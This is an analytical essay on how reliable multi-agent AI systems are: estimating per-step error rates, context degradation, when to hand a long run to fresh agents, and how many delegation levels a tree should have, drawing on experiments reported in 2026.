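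Agents have improved enormously since then, and measuring them has become harder. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January would take a human eight hours or more. Choices in the analysis also matter more now. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added longer tasks and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure"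 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Suppose each country in the running example would take a human one hour, and the workers have a half-life of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, ε = 1 − 2^(−1/12) ≈ 5.6%, and all twenty workers succeed 32% of the time. That chance would be 7% with a half-life of 5.3 hours and 81% with one of 66 hours, the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6. So a published time horizon is only a rough starting point for ε, even if the work closely resembles METR's tasks.

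### When the rate seems to fall with length

The shape of the curve matters as much as the half-life. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change over time:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T₅₀)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 (Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*).

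A lower k means a higher error rate on short subtasks. With the same half-life of 12 hours but k = 0.6, the error rate on a one-hour subtask rises from 5.6% to 14.4%, and the chance that all twenty workers succeed falls from 32% to 4%. It isn't clear from the data which curve is right. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others. But Ord notes that the length of task agents can do with 99% reliability is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Most tree designs depend on workers being this reliable, so measuring ε directly on short subtasks is much safer than extrapolating from the half-life.

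It is tempting to read k < 1 as evidence that agents get more reliable the longer they work. But the same pattern appears when nothing about the agent changes and some tasks are simply harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a worker error rate of 0%, and half are hard, with a rate of 10%. The average is 5%. If all the workers on a task face the same difficulty, the chance that twenty of them succeed is

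0.5 × 1^20 + 0.5 × 0.9^20 ≈ 56%,

whereas the average rate gives 0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

| Workers on the task | All right, using the 5% average | All right, with mixed tasks | Rate inferred from the mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 1.4% |

The last column falls even though no worker improves. By fifty workers, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Using the average error rate underestimates success when difficulty varies between tasks, because (1 − ε)^n is a convex function of ε. The 56% is an average over easy tasks, which always succeed, and hard ones, which succeed 12% of the time. A user who can tell them apart in advance should use their separate success rates.

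The effect disappears if the difficulty varies within each task. If every task has ten easy countries and ten hard ones, the chance of success is 0.9^10 ≈ 35%, slightly below the 36% predicted from the average error rate. A team should check whether its hard subtasks are concentrated in certain tasks before raising its prediction.

Ord had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. Any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, and so could METR's curve if it is shallow enough. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the rate between tasks, and got a fitted k of 0.53. The curves are even compatible with hazards that rise during each task. They therefore do not justify Ord's later conclusion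 that an agent's hazard falls as it works, although they may still help predict success on new tasks from the same mix.

Repeated runs give better evidence of uneven difficulty. Zhao notes that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, while about 60% would be if the runs were independent. Zhao also used repeated runs to estimate the hazard within tasks, after allowing for differences between them. In the main analysis of the newer data, nine of the ten leading models seemed to have a rising hazard, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. The result also depends on assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a whole one-hour task.

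### Errors that become more likely during a run

Zhao tested that assumption with a simple calculation. A model started from a given number and, at each of 24 or 48 steps, had to multiply by one listed number and add another. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got them all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Squaring the success rate on the short task (87%) predicts that 76% of the long runs will succeed, but only 72% of them reached the halfway point without an error. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps dropped further, by 31.5 percentage points, when the task had 96 steps.

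Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens for Qwen. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half as a new task with the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about that of the short task. These are arithmetic exercises with small models, so the size of the effect may be very different for a current agent doing research. Still, they are direct evidence that an error rate measured on short subtasks can be too low for the same steps inside a longer task.

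An agent's performance can also deteriorate during a run because of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to keep a running total as one new word arrived per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, so the model's first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to its later accuracy.

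To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on the next turn. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue text in the style of what came before, including its mistakes. Larger models were still vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

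When a single mistake fails the whole task, self-conditioning doesn't change the result, because it only begins after the first mistake. But it inflates an estimate of ε that includes the steps after that mistake. Later mistakes do count if the goal is the average share of correct rows. Self-conditioning may now be rare, since most current agents reason before they act, but Zhao's models also reasoned, and longer tasks still made them less accurate.

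Benchmarks that compare short tasks with long ones can't isolate these effects, because the tasks differ in more than length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly found that task structure affected how fast success declined almost as much as the choice of model did. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that in METR's data, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. An error rate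 per minute estimated on one kind of work may therefore be wrong for another kind, and even for longer tasks of the same kind.

### Twenty edits to one document

A test in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) shows several of these problems at once. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and Python code. A model makes a substantial edit, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and then gets an instruction to reverse it, which should restore the original. Software scores how much of the original content is intact. The test repeats this round trip ten times, for a total of twenty edits. Each edit happens in a fresh session, so the model gets the damaged document but not the conversation that produced it.

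The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, compared with 50% across all 19. These three models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Results varied greatly by field. 17 of the models kept Python code essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

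Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage behind the 25% average loss came from critical failures, which they define as round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. Many other round trips left the document almost unchanged, so the average doesn't describe a steady loss in a typical document. If "wrong" means at least one critical failure in the twenty edits, the error rate is 38% for Gemini, 50% for Claude and 55% for GPT 5.4. The 25% average can't go into the product formula because it measures the amount of damage, not how often a run goes wrong.

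These data also allow a simple test of whether the rate is constant. The share of runs that had had a critical failure by each point can be used to calculate the average chance per round trip that a run with no critical failure so far has its first.

| Model | Round trip 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
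| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

The critical failure rate falls for all three models. If GPT 5.4 had kept its initial rate, 78% of its runs would have had a critical failure by the end, instead of 55%. A likely reason is that documents vary in difficulty, and the harder ones fail early, so the remaining runs involve easier documents. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated edits that the model had already made without a critical failure, which probably lowered the rate further.

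Early results were also a poor guide to which model would do best in the long run. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score (91.5 and 91.1). After twenty, GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1.

### A procedure, and signs of a bad estimate

For a tree like the running example, the following procedure should give a usable estimate.

1. Write down what would make a worker's report unusable to its lead, and grade the reports by that rule. Check some of the grades by hand, including some passes.
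2. Draw test subtasks from the real workload, with the briefs, tools and context lengths that the workers will actually have. To show that ε is below some limit, plan on at least 3 divided by that limit in trials.
3. Run some items two or three times, and sort the failures by item, length and type of work.
4. If the rates clearly differ between types of task, calculate the tree's chance of success for each type and only then average.
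5. Repeat the calculation with both ends of the confidence interval for ε.

Suppose a team tests a worker on 300 countries and finds two wrong reports among 200 well-documented countries and 13 among 100 poorly documented ones. The overall error rate is 5%, which gives a 33% chance that a table of twenty countries has no errors. With separate error rates of 1% and 13%, the chance is 75% if all twenty countries are well documented and 6% if all are poorly documented. The 33% figure is therefore far off for a client who orders only one kind of table.

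Some warning signs are visible in the test data:

- The same items fail again and again. With an error rate of 5%, two independent runs of an item should both fail about once in 400 items. If both fail on one item in 40, difficulty is very uneven.
- Doubling the length of a subtask does not roughly square the success rate. A lower rate than that suggests that errors become more likely in longer runs, and a higher one suggests repair or uneven difficulty.
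- A small change in the grading rule moves ε by more than the width of its confidence interval.
- The reported error rate is 0%, with no upper limit.
- The estimate comes from an average quality score, such as "92% correct", without a count of how many outputs were unusable.
- Someone has changed the model, its tools or the wording of the briefs since the test.

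## Deciding when to split a long run among fresh agents

Splitting a long run among fresh agents keeps each agent's context short, but each new agent has only the information its predecessor passes on. Whether this helps depends on how fast errors rise as the context fills and how much information each handoff loses. Anchan and Sen built a model that expresses both effects in log-loss, then tested its predictions on a bookkeeping task.

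### Adding up the two costs

Suppose a task has L steps in sequence, and every step must go right. The task statement takes c₀ tokens, and each step adds k more, such as search results and the agent's own reasoning. By step t, a single agent therefore has c = c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Its error rate at that point is ε(c), and a graph of ε against c is called a context-degradation curve. The log-loss of the step is g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)), so the log-loss of the whole run is

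G(single) = g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + … + g(c₀ + Lk),

and the chance that every step goes right is e^(−G).

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every step. Each agent except the first starts with the task statement and a note of s tokens from its predecessor, so its context is c₀ + s + k tokens however long the task is. But each handoff has a cost h, the extra log-loss from whatever the note leaves out or gets wrong. An h of 0.02 lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The log-loss of the split run is

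G(split) = g(c₀ + k) + (L − 1) · (g(c₀ + s + k) + h).

If the curve is flat, the agent's accuracy doesn't depend on its context and every handoff is a pure loss. If the curve rises, the single agent's later steps become more and more error-prone, while those of the fresh agents do not. The simplest rising curve is a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, where g₀ is the log-loss at zero context and λ is the extra log-loss per token. The single agent's log-loss at step t then exceeds a fresh agent's by λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding up these differences and subtracting the handoffs gives the total advantage of splitting:

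G(single) − G(split) = (L − 1) · (λkL/2 − λs − h).

This is positive when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). The shortest task for which splitting pays therefore has

L* = ⌊2(h + λs)/(λk)⌋ + 1

steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and L* is at least two. Anchan and Sen call L* the crossover depth, but it counts steps in a task and not levels in a tree. The formula assumes that both systems get the same thinking budget per step, and that steps fail independently once the context length is fixed.

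### An illustrative ledger

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note has 300. They set g₀ = 0.002, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, which are plausible values and not measurements. The single agent's error rate is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the twenty-second and 19% on the hundredth. Since λk = 0.002 and λs = 0.0015,

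2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so L* = 22.

But a handoff after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent instead handles m transactions, the handoffs cost about h/m per transaction on a long task, and the growth of the context during each agent's turn costs about λkm/2. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best chunk size:

m* = √(2h/(λk)).

For the ledger this is √20 ≈ 4.5, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The table shows the model's chance of getting the whole ledger right.

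| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

The crossover at 22 applies only to handing off after every transaction. With five transactions per agent, splitting already helps for a task of eight transactions, so L* can greatly overstate how long a task must be for a split to be worthwhile. A rougher rule covers a single handoff halfway through. The second agent does L/2 steps, each with about kL/2 fewer tokens in its context, so the handoff saves about λkL²/4 and is worthwhile if this exceeds h.

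Real curves aren't straight, and their shape affects the best chunk size. If the curve levels off, a fresh agent's advantage on any one step may never exceed h, in which case a handoff after every step never helps. Longer turns can still help, because each handoff then gives several steps a shorter context. In one example by Anchan and Sen, agents that take one step each never beat the single agent, but agents that take five steps each first beat it on a nine-step task. If the curve is flat at first and then rises steeply, each agent should take as many steps as fit in the flat part.

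Note length involves a similar trade-off, because a longer note loses less information but takes up more context. When each agent takes one step, the best length is the one at which one more token reduces h by exactly λ. In some tasks, a short note can hold everything that matters. MAKER, a system that solved a puzzle of about a million moves, passes on the puzzle's complete state at every step, which makes h nearly zero.

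A second agent isn't strictly necessary, because a single agent that replaces its history with a summary gets the same shorter context at the same handoff cost. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that splitting a run where a single link connects its two parts never increases the total context cost, provided the planner knows the whole run in advance. The proof leaves out context compression, so it doesn't show that two agents are better than one that summarizes its own work.

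### The ledger experiment

To test the model, Anchan and Sen generated 100 ledgers at each of three lengths (20, 50 and 100 transactions). They had gpt-oss-20b process every ledger in two ways: as a single agent working in one growing conversation, and as a series of agents that each handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier but gave only the ID of that hold or payment, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the note.

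A run succeeded if every transaction changed the balance by the right amount and every note carried the balance forward correctly. Anchan and Sen left percentage fees out of this measure because, after one wrong balance, an agent could calculate every later fee correctly and still get the wrong amount.

They measured the curve from the single agent's 17,000 steps. The agent's error rate, excluding fees, rose from 2.1% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 6.6% at 8,000–10,000, 22.7% at 20,000–25,000 and 68.2% above 36,000. Adding irrelevant prose to the context had barely affected the same model's arithmetic, so a curve measured that way can be badly wrong for work that depends on what came before.

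Measuring h took a separate set of 100 ledgers. The model worked through twelve transactions, then did the next five twice, once with its full history and once from a note. Its error rate was 5.2% with the history and 2.0% with the note. The note therefore helped overall, but this comparison combines the benefit of a shorter context with the harm from lost information. To separate them, Anchan and Sen calculated

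h = (log-loss from the note) − (log-loss from the history) + (the saving the curve predicts from the shorter context).

Over the five transactions, the note reduced log-loss by 0.146, but the curve predicted a reduction of 0.172 from the shorter context. The lost information accounts for the difference of 0.026. One note in 100 also failed to preserve the balance, which added 0.010, for a total h of 0.036. The notes averaged 183 tokens. For notes of 137 tokens, h was 0.077, and for notes of 255 tokens it was 0.015.

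With these measurements, the model predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to beat the single agent once a run reached ten transactions. Its predictions for the three lengths were as follows.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split system, predicted | Split system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
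| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The split system won at every length, as predicted. It also won when the only criterion was an exact final balance, including fees (0.64 against 0.49, 0.18 against 0.04, and 0.10 against 0.00). The predictions for the split system are stronger evidence than those for the single agent, because they used none of the split system's runs, while the single-agent curve came from the same runs it was meant to predict. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished.

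The handoff penalty, h, is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no penalty, but also with one large enough to change which system is predicted to do better. With h at 0.18 and the same curve, the split system's predicted success on 20 transactions would fall from 61% to about 40%, below the single agent's 46%. The interval for the crossover is 6 to 27 transactions. No test used fewer than 20, so there is no evidence yet for the model's prediction that a single agent does better on short ledgers.

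The chunk-size formula is also untested. It gives 4.8 for the measured values, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had already chosen, but they didn't try any other size. Their notes listed the last twelve transactions and every open hold, which covered everything a later transaction could refer to, whereas someone designing a research task rarely knows in advance what the next agent will need. The experiment also used only one small model on one task.

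The two systems used only partly equal amounts of computation. Both could generate up to 512 tokens per transaction for reasoning and answer, but the split system's notes didn't count toward that limit, so on 20 transactions it generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. On 100 transactions they generated about the same number, and the split system read only a tenth as much input, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step. The single agent also hit the 512-token limit more often, in 5.1% of calls against 0.13%. The split system still did better on the ledgers where neither system hit the limit, though only 12 of these had 100 transactions.

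### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Some researchers have proved that several agents can't outperform a single agent, while others have proved that the advantage of using several grows without limit as tasks get longer. Anchan and Sen argue that these results conflict mainly because the proofs rest on different assumptions.

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue for using one agent in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let C be everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a multi-agent system would produce from C. The single agent could write M itself and then answer from M as the multi-agent system does, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that processing C can't add information about the right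 answer.

The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but a real model may make better use of a short note than of a long history. Tran and Kiela state that their guarantee assumes perfect use of the context, and they show that it no longer holds once the single agent sees only a degraded version of C.

Their experiments fit this reading. They gave single agents and five multi-agent designs the same limits on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, compared with 37.9% for a chain of agents that passed messages forward. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, but three of the other designs were within a percentage point. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context tokens with random ones, the chain did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant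 sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. These tests show that the ranking can reverse, but not at what length, because they corrupted the context rather than filling it with an agent's own work.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They model a multi-agent system as a network in which agents receive evidence, pass messages and eventually choose an action, and they show that a central decision-maker who sees all the same evidence and reasons perfectly does at least as well. They also show that, under a logarithmic score, the total loss along a chain is the sum of the losses at each handoff. The loss at a handoff is the information about the answer that was in the earlier message but is not in the later one. This resembles adding h at each handoff, though Anchan and Sen treat it as an analogy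 because their h is a measured loss of reliability in agents that don't reason perfectly.

How much a handoff loses depends heavily on its design. Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 200 multiple-choice questions. A single agent got 90.7% right, a chain of two got 41.2%, and a chain of five got 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent version its instructions were to analyze the question without answering it. Going from one agent to two added about 0.79 in log-loss, more than twenty times the ledger's h. On a subset of 50 questions, passing on a probability for each option instead of prose raised the three-agent score from 58.1% to 75.2%.

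The theorem does not rule out using more agents to gather more evidence. Ao and colleagues prove that an additional source can help when it provides information the system doesn't already have. On questions about fictional entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. If one agent can't read everything that twenty workers can, comparing those workers with a central agent that has already read it all is little help in deciding whether to use them.

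On the other side, Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a task of d steps. A single agent gets each step right with probability σ, so it succeeds with probability σ^d. In their multi-agent system, N agents attempt every step independently, and an aggregator picks a right answer with probability r if there is one. Their proofs use a success probability of

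(r · [1 − (1 − σ)^N])^d.

If the expression in the outer brackets is greater than σ, the ratio of the multi-agent system's success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as d increases, even when both rates approach zero. For example, with σ = 0.9, N = 3 and r = 0.95, the multi-agent system succeeds 35% of the time on 20 steps and the single agent 12%. On 100 steps, the multi-agent system is about 200 times as likely to succeed as the single agent, but it succeeds only 0.5% of the time.

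Tang and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-32B on 900 arithmetic problems and on a writing task. Groups of four to six agents, including one that summarized, had a larger advantage over a single agent when the tasks required more steps. This supports their prediction, but the groups used more computation, so the result doesn't show that a single agent would have benefited less from the same computation. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 percentage points below baselines that sampled one model repeatedly or had a matched budget.

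The results make the following assumptions.

| Result | One agent errs more as its context grows | Handoffs can lose information | Equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela, main theorem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ao and colleagues | No | Yes | Not modelled |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Anchan and Sen | Yes | Yes | Yes, per step |

The first three theorems leave out the benefit of a fresh context, so they can't be used to decide when to split a long run. Tang and colleagues' result is really about repeating each step, which can help even when the context-degradation curve is flat. Anchan and Sen explain the conflict between the theorems well, but their experiment confirms only the side of the crossover where splitting works better.

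### Testing a handoff on real work

A worker's overall success rate doesn't show whether it needs a handoff. The worker in the earlier example, which completes 80% of its 30-step subtasks, could have a constant error rate of 0.74% per step. Any handoff that loses information would then lower its success rate. But the same 80% could come from an error rate that rises steadily from 0.16% on the first step to 1.3% on the last. In that case, a handoff halfway would reduce log-loss by about 0.09, before counting the loss h that the handoff adds. With h at 0.036, as on the ledgers, success would rise to about 84%.

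The most direct test is to pause a sample of runs at the proposed handoff and finish each one twice, once from the full history and once from a note. If the runs that start from notes succeed more often, the handoff helps at that point, and the team doesn't need to estimate h or λ. The model is useful for predicting results with longer tasks or different chunk sizes. The ledger experiment suggests that 100 pairs are too few to estimate h precisely.

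The failures in such a test can also show what to change. If fresh agents mostly fail because they lack a certain fact, the note should include it, and giving each agent a longer turn would only make the problem less frequent. If they repeat a wrong value from the note, the error arose before the handoff, and a fresh context can't fix it. An estimate of h well below zero suggests that the curve omits some effect, such as self-conditioning, where seeing earlier mistakes leads an agent to make more. The note may have left those mistakes out.

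## Choosing how many levels a tree should have

Each report in a tree can lose information, as can a note passed along a sequence. If a worker finds something important, its lead must include it in the regional report, and the root must then include it in the final result. An extra level gives each agent less to read but adds a report that can omit the finding. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models this trade-off and estimates its size from recorded runs.

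### The retention law

Suppose a task has N findings, such as facts, test results or web pages. In He's model, an agent that receives b items passes on any one of them with probability

r(b) = C · b^(−δ).

C is the chance of passing on an item that arrives alone, and δ sets how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for space. The leaves of this tree are findings, not agents, so a single agent that reads everything counts as one level. The running example has a depth of two, but three levels if each worker reads many sources.

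A single agent keeps each finding with probability C · N^(−δ), so on average it delivers C · N^(1−δ) of them. In a tree with k levels and a fan-out of b throughout, N = b^k, and every finding must survive k reports. The expected number that reach the final result is

N · (C · b^(−δ))^k = C^k · N · (b^k)^(−δ) = C^k · N^(1−δ).

Narrower contexts therefore don't make up for the losses from extra levels. With 400 findings, a single agent has a crowding penalty of 400^(−δ). In a two-level tree with a fan-out of 20, each agent's penalty is only 20^(−δ), but it applies to every finding twice, so the product is again 400^(−δ). The only difference is that C also applies twice, and since C can't exceed one, the extra level can't help.

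This depends on the power law holding for small batches as well as large ones. Suppose instead that an agent passes on everything in a batch of up to eight findings, and crowding begins only above that size. A single agent given 64 findings would then keep each with probability (64/8)^(−0.34) ≈ 0.49 and deliver about 32 of them, while two levels with a fan-out of eight would deliver all 64. He advises using the widest fan-out that loses almost nothing.

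### Estimating the constants

To estimate δ, He used 600 recorded runs of a research agent that searched the web and then chose which results to open. The median run found about 127 sources and used eight. Runs that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many, but hard questions could have raised both numbers. He therefore also tracked 98,768 individual links, comparing links that the agent had similar numbers of chances to open after they arrived. Among links with 6 to 12 chances left, the agent used 11.5% of those that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 links, and 3.0% of those that arrived when it held more than 250. The fit across all groups gave δ = 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38.

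The estimate of C comes from 16,082 cases in which a search returned results and the agent wrote its next turn. A result counted as kept if that turn mentioned its link or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 cases where the search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571. A two-level tree would then keep 57% of the findings that a single agent would, a three-level tree 33% and a four-level tree 19%.

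The two constants describe different things, though. When the agent received between 5 and about 41 results, it mentioned roughly a third of them in its next turn, regardless of batch size, but crowding reduced how many it eventually used. The immediate rates may be more relevant for a lead agent that reads all its workers' reports at once, and they are even less favourable to depth. Two levels with a fan-out of five would keep 0.308² ≈ 9.5% of findings, while the agent kept 39% of the results in batches of about 28.

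A bigger problem, which he acknowledges, is that C counts many of these results as lost even though the agent had no use for them. Reports are also meant to leave some things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions across 5,115 sessions, but a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

If a lead has asked for five country reports and has five rows to fill in, He's constants imply that it would include all five only 0.4% of the time, which is hard to believe. C is probably much closer to one for this kind of work. At C = 0.95, ignoring any loss from briefs, three levels would keep 90% of what a single agent keeps.

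C also depends on how agents pass material to one another. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a system in which agents can hand over their full history as a stored variable instead of summarizing it. After 65 successive delegations, an agent searched that history, found all the relevant lectures and answered correctly. In a comparison system, agents had to copy information manually and lost it along the way.

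### Misunderstood briefs

An extra level also adds a brief that an agent can misunderstand. A tree with k levels has k − 1 briefs on the path from the root to a finding. If μ is the chance that an agent does what the brief was meant to ask, the expected number of findings becomes

C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ).

He estimated μ from 1,012 multi-agent runs with annotated failures. The annotations show whether a run had a coordination failure but not which brief caused it. If each brief goes wrong independently with probability q, a run with h briefs has a failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^h. He fitted this curve with a separate baseline for each of five agent frameworks and got q ≈ 0.061, or about one brief in sixteen, so μ = 0.939.

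Each extra level then multiplies the number of findings by 0.571 × 0.939 ≈ 0.536. A tree with two levels keeps 53.6% as many findings as a single agent, one with three levels keeps 28.7% and one with four keeps 15.4%.

The evidence for μ comes largely from one framework, the only one whose runs varied clearly in both handoffs and failures. The estimate is also too low, because runs that are going badly tend to produce more handoffs and because the formula counts a misunderstood brief as the loss of a whole branch.

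But μ can be far worse on unfamiliar subjects. In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, GPT-5 often added to its briefs what kind of work a title referred to. On the dataset of books, these additions were right 93% of the time for older titles but only 6% for titles too recent for its training data. Across all their models and datasets, forced delegation averaged 77% on older facts, the same as a single agent, but 66% on recent ones, compared with 75% for a single agent.

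A brief can also fail by leaving something out. In a case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 had to build a program to review contracts. The orchestrator's instructions specified that attachments would arrive in a field called "file_data", but the orchestrator left that name out of its brief to the coding agent. The coding agent guessed "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never read a contract.

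The choice of model matters too. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored models on how reliably they delegated. The two strongest models scored about 0.85, Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70, and the fast, cheap models scored 0.42–0.45.

### Errors in the root's context

Adding levels loses findings, so a single agent would always be best if the extra levels didn't also protect the root from errors. Leads and workers discard their contexts when they finish, but the root's context lasts for the whole task, and a wrong item that enters it can affect everything afterwards.

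Deleting an item from that context is expensive. Providers cache the beginning of a prompt so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and a deletion invalidates the cache for everything after it. In an example from *Context Has a Price* (2026), cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, and an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 more. Rebuilding the cache adds the cost of 4,500 fresh tokens, and each later request saves the cost of 100, so the deletion takes 45 requests to pay for itself.

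Let ε be the chance that an item entering the root's context is wrong. A single agent takes in all N items, but the root of a k-level tree takes in only N^(1/k) reports, so the chance that none is wrong is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

Suppose each of the twenty workers in the running example reads 20 sources, for a total of 400, and ε is 2%. He's constants give the following values for trees with the same fan-out at every level.

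| Levels | Findings delivered | Items the root reads | Chance that none is wrong | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 | 400 | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 20 | 67% | 10.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 86% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 91% | 4.2 |

He maximizes the last column. Taking its logarithm, differentiating with respect to k and setting the slope to zero gives

ε · N^(1/k) · ln N / k² = ln(1/(Cμ)).

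The left side is the benefit of further depth, which shrinks as k grows, and the right side is the constant penalty for each level, about 0.62. For 400 findings, the left side is 0.60 at k = 2, so the best tree has two levels. The best number of levels rises very slowly with the size of the task. With ε at 2%, it is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and nine for 10^16.

A second level is better than a single agent if ε · (N − √N) is greater than about 0.62. With N = 40 findings, ε must be above about 1.8%.

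This argument assumes that a mistake disappears with the context of the lead that read it. But a silent error can easily end up in the lead's report, as the wrong dates did in the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues. Depth improves accuracy only if leads pass on wrong findings less often than right ones. If they pass on both equally often, a deeper tree delivers fewer wrong findings only because it delivers fewer findings of any kind, and the share that is wrong stays the same.

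The formula also treats one wrong item as a total failure. The table gives a single agent that reads 400 sources almost no chance of success, yet a report based on hundreds of sources is usually still usable if one page is wrong. He lists this assumption as a limitation, and it strongly affects the model's predictions.

### How often people delegate, and what it costs

To compare the model with practice, He examined recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With the constants above, the model implies that 70.1% of the sessions should have used two or more levels. Only 563 of 7,244 (7.8%) started a subagent, and none of those subagents delegated further. When an agent delegated, it usually started one subagent at a time.

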